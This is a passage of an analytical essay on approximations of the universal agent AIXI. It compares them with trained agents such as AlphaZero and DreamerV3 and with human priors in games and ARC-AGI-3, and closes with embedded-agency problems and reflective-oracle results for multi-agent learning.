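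Later approximations of AIXI use more knowledge supplied by people. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets a designer describe useful features in formal logic, and tests the agent on controlling epidemics in a contact network. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) lets a person supply new candidate models while the agent is running. Both methods widen the range of environments the agent can handle, but the agent no longer learns from scratch.

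These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agents that learned to play Atari games and Go from raw experience used deep neural networks instead of context trees, and Aslanides and colleagues credited their success largely to how well such networks scale. Recent attempts to connect AIXI to practice therefore start from prediction, which neural networks do well.

### Replacing planning with prediction

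An agent can avoid searching through possible futures if it can predict how well it will do. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, which keeps a weighted mixture of environments and adds a weighted mixture of policies to predict its own behaviour. It uses both to estimate how much reward it would get from taking each action and then behaving as usual, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Because its later behaviour improves in the same way, repeated small improvements can replace a long search.

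Kim and Lee agree with an earlier criticism that the proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relies on unjustified assumptions. They fix this by having the agent choose actions at random with a small fixed probability τ, so that it keeps testing its predictions for actions it would not otherwise take. They then prove that the agent eventually stays within ε of optimal, though it can't do better because it never stops taking random actions.

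Their own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. For each action, it predicts only the return over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it acts at random. AIQI is the first *model-free* universal agent with an optimality proof.

Each return combines the rewards from H steps, so the agent can't learn from it until the last of those rewards arrives. If H is 4, the return for step 99 depends on the rewards at steps 99 to 102, so the agent can't use it at step 100. AIQI therefore runs N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each one learns from the returns at every Nth step. By the time a predictor makes its next prediction, the return for its previous one is complete.

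The theorem's conditions are very demanding. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, Kim and Lee's formulas require 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 predictors. The agent may act at random no more than once in 10,000 steps, yet the proof relies on random actions to produce any sequence of about 390 steps that might be better than the agent's usual behaviour. With two actions, the proof guarantees near-optimality only once the prediction error falls below about 10^(−1,682). AIQI may well perform better than the proof guarantees, but the theorem gives no reason to expect success within a feasible lifetime.

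The proof also assumes that each predictor's hypotheses include the true one, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is harder for AIQI to meet than for AIXI, because the returns depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the predictors. The repaired version of Self-AIXI has a similar problem, since its list of policies must include its own policy. One can satisfy the condition with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, but this device is hypothetical and ordinary computers don't have one.

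AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from a record of someone else's actions. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the learner takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then makes a mistake, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. A clumsy teacher who starts with action 1 finishes correctly only 15% of the time. After watching for long enough, AIQI values action 1 at 0.15 and avoids it, because it has learned the teacher's average reward after that start. AIXI would learn the rule and complete the task.

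Kim and Lee compared a runnable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, using context-tree weighting for both. AIQI collected more reward in the same computing time because it doesn't simulate futures. But they let AIQI run for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI for only 10,000, and they gave MC-AIXI fewer simulations than the 2011 experiments had used. The comparison supports AIQI where computing power is scarce and experience is plentiful, but an agent learning in the physical world faces the opposite conditions.

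### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to behave like a Bayesian predictor without being programmed with Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. After three heads, the two coins have weights of 1/2 and 1/2 × 1/8, which normalise to 8/9 and 1/9. The next flip is therefore heads with probability 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94. The usual training objective penalises a network by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Predicting 0.94 after three heads minimises the average penalty, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer.

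Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the coins with randomly generated programs for a universal Turing machine. Solomonoff defined his prior as the distribution of the outputs of all such programs, so the predictor that minimises the average penalty on those outputs is Solomonoff's. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on outputs of this kind. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

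The limiting argument assumes unlimited training data, programs with no limit on running time, a network large enough to represent the best predictor, and a training method that finds it. A real experiment meets none of these conditions. The programs have to stop after a fixed number of steps, which excludes the long computations that make Solomonoff's predictor powerful. Also, no network small enough to run in practice can learn to predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

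Even so, this seems to me the most promising direct approximation. It does the computationally heavy search during training, so the finished network needs only a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, and its designers don't have to choose a small set of hypotheses by hand. But it produces a predictor, not an agent. Turning it into an agent would require adding actions and planning, and training it on environments that respond to what it does.

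### Does pretraining on text approximate universal induction?

Large language models are trained with the same objective, but on human text instead of random programs. Their supporters sometimes describe this pretraining as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and part of the argument is mathematical.

Predicting well and compressing well are the same task. A predictor that gives a symbol probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a predictor to minimise log loss therefore minimises the length of the encoded text. Solomonoff's predictor also favours short descriptions, and it compresses data to within a constant number of bits of the best that any computable predictor could achieve.

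Experiments suggest that this ability extends beyond text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced small image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG format, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC format.

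These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one-gigabyte data sets it compressed, and in Solomonoff's theory every bit of the program counts. A defender can answer that the training program is short, and that a network can predict each piece of text before training on it. Someone with the same training program could then decode the compressed text without receiving the finished weights. This reply is fair for the training data as a whole, and it agrees with the view that AIXI corresponds to the training procedure and not to the trained model.

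The rest of the argument is an analogy. A model trained on text weights a pattern by how often it occurs in what people write, whereas Solomonoff's prior weights it by the length of its program. Weighting by frequency may be more useful for most purposes, since it captures knowledge of our world, but it gives no particular advantage to a short program whose output nobody has ever written about. Training may also favour simple patterns, but nobody has proved that it favours them by anything like 2^(−K).

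No one has proved that a pretrained model keeps learning in the way the theory requires. Solomonoff's predictor can revise the weights it gives to hypotheses forever, but a language model with fixed parameters can adapt only to what fits in its context, and a network that continues training may lose what it learned earlier. Kim and Lee point out that the theory of universal agents avoids this problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner.

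No one has proved a bound on how much worse a trained network predicts a new source of data than the best program for that source does. Solomonoff's bound covers every computable source, but a bound for networks would be valuable even if it covered only some well-defined class of sources. Without one, good compression of images and speech is evidence that pretraining produces a broad predictor, but not that it produces a universal one.

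### What would count as a scalable approximation

If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no fast method can approximate AIXI in every environment with a short program. A useful theorem would have to cover a narrower class that excludes environments where acting well requires breaking these generators, but still includes environments like ours. It would also have to show that computing time and the number of steps of experience needed both grow moderately with the length of the environment's program, perhaps with its square or cube. AIXItl meets neither requirement, and the results for Self-AIXI and AIQI don't limit how long learning takes.

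Experimenters could look for the same pattern without a theorem. They could run one unchanged agent in a series of environments with increasingly long programs, and measure both the experience and the computing it needs to come within a fixed distance of the optimum. For brute-force search, computing time doubles with each additional bit of program length. If the experience and computing an agent needed rose by only a few per cent per bit over hundreds of bits, it would be a scalable approximation for that series. A high score on a fixed set of tasks could not establish this, because a specialised system can also score highly.

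## What trained agents show about learning from scratch

Unlike theorems about whole classes of environments, trained agents can show how much practice a real learner needs for chess or a video game. Several have learned difficult games without human examples, and their designers counted the games or steps it took.

### Games learned without human data

AlphaZero began with random moves and learned chess from about 44 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. The program became stronger than any person and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million.

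*Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that chess has about 10^47 possible positions. If a game contains about 100 positions, AlphaZero's 44 million games covered fewer than one in 10^37 of them. An agent that had to learn about every position separately could not have learned to play well from those games. AlphaZero's neural network applied what it learned in one position to similar ones, so worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic for games with this much regularity.

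Programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, which AIXI would have to learn. The program used them to look ahead and to choose legal moves.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each team can see only in part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it beat OG, the reigning world champions. By OpenAI's estimate, it had practised for about 45,000 years of game time over ten months. Its designers also helped it a good deal by giving it the state of the game directly, so it did not have to interpret images, and by rewarding it for intermediate results such as kills and gold as well as for winning.

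*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) reports a test of DreamerV3, an agent that had to interpret pictures as it searched for a diamond in Minecraft. Players of this game gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. The agent consists of three neural networks: a world model that predicts what would follow from possible actions, a critic that estimates how much reward would come later, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor trains on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, so the agent can learn a great deal from each step it takes in the real game.

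Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) converts to 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agents' limit of 100 million steps is about 4,000 times as many, but this comparison leaves out the players' earlier practice.

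DreamerV3 used no human examples, but the experimenters made the task much easier by rewarding the agent for obtaining each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, such as an iron pickaxe. The agent's discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. From 24,000 steps away, a reward given only for the diamond would be worth about 10^(−31) of its full value. If the items were evenly spaced, 2,000 steps apart, the next reward would be worth about 0.25% of its full value, which is small but gives the agent something to learn from.

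Hafner and colleagues also used a setting from earlier work that makes blocks easier for an agent to break. A player normally has to hold a key down to break a block, and an agent that chooses its actions partly at random keeps letting go. If a block took 30 steps to break and the agent pressed the key half the time, it would succeed on about one attempt in a billion, with no reward for partial progress.

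"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" reports that, when parts of the training were switched off, DreamerV3 turned out to rely mainly on learning to predict its observations and much less on its rewards. This agrees with the theory, in which prediction needs far less experience than finding good actions by trial and error. Larger networks also needed fewer environment steps, so more computation can replace some of the experience an agent needs.

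### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games, tests how well an agent learns from little experience. The agent may take 100,000 actions in each game, which is about two hours of play. Researchers express its result as a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 0% means that the agent did no better than random play, and 100% means that it matched a person given a similar chance to practise. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% for an agent of the same family as DreamerV3, but a few very high scores raise that mean. The median was only 71.3%, so on half of the games the agent scored below three quarters of the human level. DreamerV3 itself had a median of 49%.

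EfficientZero V2 (2024), which searches ahead before every action, held the record according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The original EfficientZero had already reached a median of 109% in 2021. Hafner and colleagues note, however, that it restarted levels early to get more varied data, which makes comparison difficult. Agents remain far behind humans on some games. The best agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 1,204.5 on Alien, where the human score is 7,128 and random play earns 184.8. That is a human-normalised score of about 15%.

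In the game Freeway, a small hint can replace a large amount of experience. The agent earns a reward only when it has crossed a whole road, and an agent that moves at random will almost certainly not do so in the time allowed. For this one game, DyMoDreamer's developers reduced the randomness of the agent's actions to almost nothing to stop it wandering back and forth. The agent therefore did not have to discover what they already knew, that crossing a road requires going in one direction.

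| System | Task | Experience | Human comparison | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | About 44 million games | Stronger than any person | The exact rules, also used for planning |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions | A fast simulator, direct access to the game state, rewards for intermediate results |
| DreamerV3 | A diamond in Minecraft | 100 million steps, or 58 days | 20 minutes for experienced players | Rewards for 12 items, easier block breaking |
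| DyMoDreamer | 26 Atari games | 2 hours per game | Median of 71.3% of the human score | The game score as reward, a special setting for Freeway |

These agents have learned far harder tasks than MC-AIXI's three-card poker. They show that an agent can learn complex behaviour with no human examples. But none learned from scratch in the strictest sense, because people who already understood the task supplied rules, well-placed rewards or suitable settings.

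### Why simulators matter

OpenAI Five could practise for 45,000 years because many copies of the game ran at once, faster than normal speed. On average, it gained experience about 54,000 times as fast as a single player could. DreamerV3 used far less computing, but its 58 days of play took nine days on one graphics processor. A simulator can also restart immediately after a mistake, without any damage.

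*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* explains why robots rarely learn by trial and error. Letting a half-trained policy control a robot may be unsafe, someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and someone or something has to judge the result in real time. The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, therefore learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recorded experience, without practising in the game. This makes the method more useful for robots, but the agent does not learn from its own interaction with the environment.

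A robot learning to make omelettes, at ten minutes per attempt including cleanup, would need almost two years for 100,000 attempts. A hundred robots that shared what they learned would need a week, though they would still use several hundred thousand eggs. Fleets are the best reply to the complaint that physical practice is slow, but they still gather experience far more slowly than a simulator. A thousand robots would take 45 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five.

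Social skills are even harder to practise at speed. In chess, an agent can play against a copy of itself because the rules determine who has won. Two copies that learn to communicate may settle on any code that earns them reward, and nothing in their practice would make that code resemble English. To learn how people negotiate, an agent needs either people, who respond at human speed, or a simulation of people, which somebody has to build from knowledge of how people behave.

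A simulator also contains its author's knowledge of the environment, which is easy to supply for chess and very hard for cooking. DreamerV3 learns its own simulator, as Javed recommends, but an agent that does this must first gather experience to learn from.

### Complex play and general skill

A game can require complicated play without requiring much generality. AlphaZero used one design for chess, shogi and Go, which *Learning to Play* calls surprising because researchers had previously built the strongest program for each game separately. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that mastered chess had no training in Go and would have needed millions of games to learn it.

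DreamerV3 is more general. Hafner and colleagues trained it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including robot simulations, mazes and Atari games, and it beat many methods designed for a single kind of task. It could not succeed in Minecraft by memorising a map, because the game generates a new world for every attempt. But it started each task with an untrained network. Hafner and colleagues name learning a single world model across different domains as a goal for future research.

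If one compares AIXI with the training procedure, as Genewein and colleagues do, DreamerV3 is real evidence for a general learner, because one unchanged procedure learned many different things. But a person who has learned 150 games will usually learn the next one faster. A procedure that starts each game from scratch must gather all the experience it needs every time, and could never learn a skill that requires more than a lifetime of experience.

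### What people bring to a new game

People who pick up a new game quickly have usually spent decades learning about other things. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile creature. Then they changed how the game looked without changing its structure or the shortest route through it. For example, they replaced the key, spikes and ladders with blocks of plain colour, so players could no longer guess what each object was for.

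A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but were not told the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 min | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 min | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 min | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 min | 10.7 |
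| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 min | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 min | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 min | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 min | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. A player who knows what a key is can therefore guess what the game is likely to reward, while an agent that learns from scratch has to discover it. More general knowledge mattered even more, since players lost the most time when they could not tell where the objects were or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike.

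With all these clues gone, people moved almost at random and took 11 times as long. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to persuade people to finish. They also stopped everyone at 30 minutes, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

That version kept the physics and controls the same. Dubey and colleagues also made two others, one with the whole game turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, and one with the arrow keys reversed. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes. They then built a version that removed visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played the game hundreds of times.

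To check that the new pictures weren't simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too difficult for any agent they had. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way. This builds in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things, so even an agent like this has some knowledge before it sees any data.

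Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap between people and agents. In a preliminary test on the smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses, and another 40 needed about 6,500 on a version with meaningless pictures. The agent needed about four million steps on either version. People's advantage therefore fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Removing all the visual clues from the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11, but no agent solved that game for comparison. The experiment can't show whether people owe the rest of their advantage to knowledge they kept, such as how falling works and that games have goals, or to learning better from each step.

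It also doesn't show that the knowledge is innate. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the different parts of it in roughly the order of their importance for the game. At two months they expect objects to move as connected wholes, by three to five months they begin to group similar things, and only at 18 to 24 months do they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately. Infants could have learned all this from experience, and the same is true of the knowledge in Lake and colleagues' evidence.

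A defender of learning from scratch can count a human player's whole life as practice. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, while DreamerV3 played Minecraft for about 1,400, so by this count the agent used about 1% as much experience. This comparison overstates the agent's efficiency, because the player also learned to cook, talk and drive in those hours.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a visible princess and hidden rewards. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found the hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much. The players made the same mistake as the version of AIXI that never tries action B.

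### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is currently the most direct test of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has several levels. The player can press a few keys, select a cell, or undo a move. Nobody explains the goal or the controls, and nothing on the screen moves until the player acts.

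*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to exclude learned culture. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". The designers do assume that players understand objects, basic geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Lake and colleagues attribute much the same priors to infants. To rule out lucky guessing, the designers required levels that a player acting at random would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed first levels to be easier.

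The scoring follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill. For each level, the scorer compares the number of actions a system used, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try. *ARC-AGI-3* and *VISTA* (2026) print the upper limit slightly differently, and *VISTA* gives the official scorer's formula as

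level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level gets zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

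The scorer counts every action in the game, whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio penalises unguided exploration especially heavily. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. The test is therefore suited to measuring how much experience a learner needs, but it ignores computation, which is half of what Wang means by limited resources.

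The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So each game can be solved by some people without training, but a typical person may fail some of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, leading AI models scored close to zero. The highest score, as revised in April, was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A system could earn that score by matching people on the first of five levels in one of 13 games and failing everything else. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

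That score comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one carries forward only the notes the model writes. With another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison of that 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

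Astra also needed few actions to solve the games. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. Brute-force methods still do, but Astra worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. But it used a lot of computing. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

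### Learned priors and blank starts

Like other large language models, Astra had learned from an enormous amount of human data before its first game, so it did not start from scratch. Its result is strong evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar game in very few steps if it starts with enough knowledge. It is also evidence that designers don't have to build concepts such as objects and goals into a system by hand, since a model can evidently learn something with the same function from data.

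Some of that knowledge may have been closer to the test than the designers wanted. The foundation found signs that the training data for Google's Gemini 3 included material from the two earlier ARC benchmarks: the model used their colour codes without being given them. The foundation reduced this problem in ARC-AGI-3 by deliberately making the private games different from the public ones. But training on thousands of similar games could still help a model, and outsiders can't check what it was trained on.

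Agents without pretraining have done less well, but the official test gives them little chance. It stops a system after five times the number of actions a human needs on a level, so if people need 50 actions, the agent gets 250. That is hardly enough for an untrained network to learn that the screen contains objects. The best result from a small network came from StochasticGoose, Tufa Labs' entry in a 2025 preview competition. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, explored those first, and won with 12.58% on three hidden games. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs also won the first milestone prize of the 2026 competition, this time with a small pretrained language model that writes and runs code as it plays. One team's change of method is weak evidence, but it fits what Lake and Chollet would have predicted.

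Sutton and Silver can reply that these games are designed to suit human knowledge. People already have the concepts needed to solve every one of them, so the games can't show whether experience would take an agent beyond those concepts. This reply is fair, but their side, including Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, still has no comparable success.

Researchers could easily redraw the ARC-AGI-3 games as Dubey and colleagues redrew theirs, with decoys, misleading shapes and no consistent appearance, and test Astra again. If it needed ten times as many actions, as people did in Dubey's redrawn games, its efficiency would depend on prior knowledge of how things look and behave. If it needed only a few more, it would have learned something more general from its training, perhaps a way of testing hypotheses that works whatever the world looks like.

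A direct test of learning from scratch would train an agent without human data, over one long lifetime in many different environments. A fair budget would be 420 million decisions, which is what a person makes in 20 years at one per waking second. The researchers would then give the agent games it had never seen and count the actions it took. The training environments could not imitate the test games, because the designers would then be passing on their own knowledge by choosing what the agent practiced.

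At DreamerV3's rate of 100 million steps for one difficult task, the whole budget would cover about four tasks, so the agent could succeed only if learning each task made the next much quicker to learn. If it came close to human efficiency on the new games, Silver and Sutton would be right that experience can supply the priors that Lake and Zador consider necessary at the start. If its 150th environment still took as many steps as its first, while an identical network pretrained on human data learned quickly, that would be good evidence that learning from scratch is too slow, but not proof, because someone might still invent a better learning algorithm.

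## Whether an agent outside its world can model general problem solving

Every trained agent in the last section ran on a computer that its game could not affect. DreamerV3's character could fall into lava in Minecraft, but the lava could not damage the graphics processor that chose its moves. AIXI has this protection by definition, because its actions are computed outside the environment and it interacts with the environment only by sending actions and receiving percepts. Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" compares an agent of this kind to a person playing a video game. People and robots, by contrast, are *embedded* agents. The brain or chip that does their thinking is part of the world they think about, so other things in that world can damage, change or copy it.

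Critics call AIXI's separation from its world "Cartesian", after Descartes's view that mind and body are different substances. They argue that even if AIXI were computable, a robot running it would make mistakes that a much weaker reasoner could avoid.

### The anvil problem

Much of this criticism comes from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation. They imagine such a robot doing so well at science that its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem.

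Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop responding, so AIXI can in a sense consider its own end. But a program that stops when an anvil lands needs extra instructions. If these take 20 bits, the program has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without them. Both programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so earlier experience never changes the ratio of their weights.

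A specialist in AIXI, replying anonymously, saw no real difference between a world that goes silent and one that returns a black picture and the worst possible reward forever. AIXI also considers worlds of the second kind. It may not know that an anvil is fatal before encountering one, but the same is true of any other learner, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. The specialist suggested training AIXI as parents train children, by giving it very low rewards whenever it starts to do something dangerous.

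The reply is right that most of the difficulty is the familiar problem of traps. Still, people know that anvils are fatal without testing this on themselves, because they have seen what heavy objects do to other bodies. AIXI could make part of this inference. A program that simulates the room and outputs what the camera records will predict, without a special rule about anvils, that a crushed camera records nothing. It is less certain what reward AIXI would predict. The robot will avoid the anvil if most of the weight is on programs that output 0 for a crushed reward receiver, but it will prefer the anvil to a dull job with a reward of 0.4 if most of the weight is on programs that output random numbers averaging 0.5.

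A designer could correct this with a better prior or more experience, without changing the definition of AIXI. The robot would then avoid the anvil for roughly the right reason, but it would still assume that it will keep choosing actions after the anvil lands.

### Faults and changes in the agent itself

The specialist's defence also covers many changes to the robot's body. Suppose that, after step 718, the command that used to move the left arm moves the right one. A program can describe this change, so AIXI can learn about it as part of its environment. The same is true of a damaged camera or a stronger motor.

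The defence fails when the change affects how the agent chooses. AIXI updates its beliefs only on percepts and takes its own actions as given, so it doesn't model what caused them. Suppose the robot can work in a cool room, where its reward is 0.7 per step, or in a hot room. In the hot room, its reward is 1 for pressing the right button and 0 for pressing the wrong one, but the heat makes it press the wrong button half the time, so it averages 0.5 per step.

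If the heat disturbs the wiring between the chip and the arm, AIXI learns that its commands often fail in the hot room and works in the cool one. If the heat instead disturbs the chip, so that the robot *selects* the wrong button, the history contains right choices followed by 1 and wrong choices followed by 0, as AIXI predicted. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose correctly from now on, so it values the hot room at 1 and goes back. It can repeat this mistake forever because no percept contradicts its beliefs.

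MIRI researchers built a small game in which an agent has to change its own code. A robot carrying goods worth $1 meets a second robot carrying goods worth $100. The second robot will swap only if the first few places of the first robot's memory contain a simple program that it can see is certain to hand over the $1 goods. A short fixed program wins easily, but AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, never wins, however often it plays, because its output controls the robot's movements and not the memory in which AIXItl runs.

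Any agent fails in some game designed to punish it, but this game doesn't single out AIXItl. It rewards any program that can make a visible commitment. A defender can correctly say that an AIXItl *outside* the game, asked to write the robot's program, would write one that wins, but nobody can put an agent outside the real world. One could also connect AIXItl's output to its own memory, but once it had overwritten itself, the theorems about AIXItl would no longer describe the robot.

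### Other agents of equal power

Trading and negotiating require an agent to predict other agents, who are trying to predict it. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn to predict each other in a game that they know and repeat forever. Each player must give some prior probability to the strategies that the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth, which Kim and Lee's proofs also need. If each player also plays the best response to its beliefs, the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

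The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players consider a list of strategies. Each strategy cooperates until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is itself on the list. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on it. Adding that response can change the opponent's best response, which may then have to be added too, and so on.

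AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale, because its hypotheses leave out every world that contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs interact, neither one's hypotheses include the true environment, so the guarantee that their predictions become accurate no longer applies. This doesn't prove that they would perform badly.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, the hypothetical device mentioned earlier. It answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

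This freedom to answer at random prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where a random answer is allowed.

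An agent can choose between two actions, A and B, by the same method. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2, where V(A) and V(B) are the values of the actions, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the agent takes A. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. A player needs to do this in a game where an opponent could exploit any predictable choice.

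Leike and colleagues replace AIXI's list of environments with every environment that a program can compute using the oracle. They prove that, for each environment on this list, some program with access to the oracle acts optimally. The Bayesian mixture over the list is also on the list, so a program using the oracle can compute the actions of an agent that plans with this mixture. When several such agents play a computable game, the environment each one faces is therefore on its list, so each has its grain of truth.

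The oracle is also closer to computable than it sounds. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an algorithm can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers until each one settles. In the proof, the algorithm lists rough answers to the first k questions, checks them by running the programs for k steps, and then tries to extend them to the next question with twice the precision. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

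### What the agents learn about each other

An agent with a grain of truth may still play badly. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give each player a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect disaster if it breaks a certain rule. The first player's rule is to show heads, heads, tails and repeat, and the second's is to always show heads. The second player wins only one round in three, though it could win every round by showing the opposite of whatever the first is about to show. It never tries this because neither player knows at the start what game it is in, and the second expects disaster if it shows tails.

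If the players use Thompson sampling instead, they explore enough to escape this problem. In every computable game, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also doesn't cover how the players would behave in situations that never arise, since they can't learn about those.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where Bayesian players know the game. Their proof covers that setting and allows more than two actions. They also show how to give Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own behaviour, the grain of truth that its optimality proof assumed.

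All of these results assume that every player consults the same oracle. This is a substantial assumption because many games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle selects one consistent set of mutual beliefs that all the players know. Real drivers need a law or a custom to do this. The theorems don't cover players whose oracles disagree.

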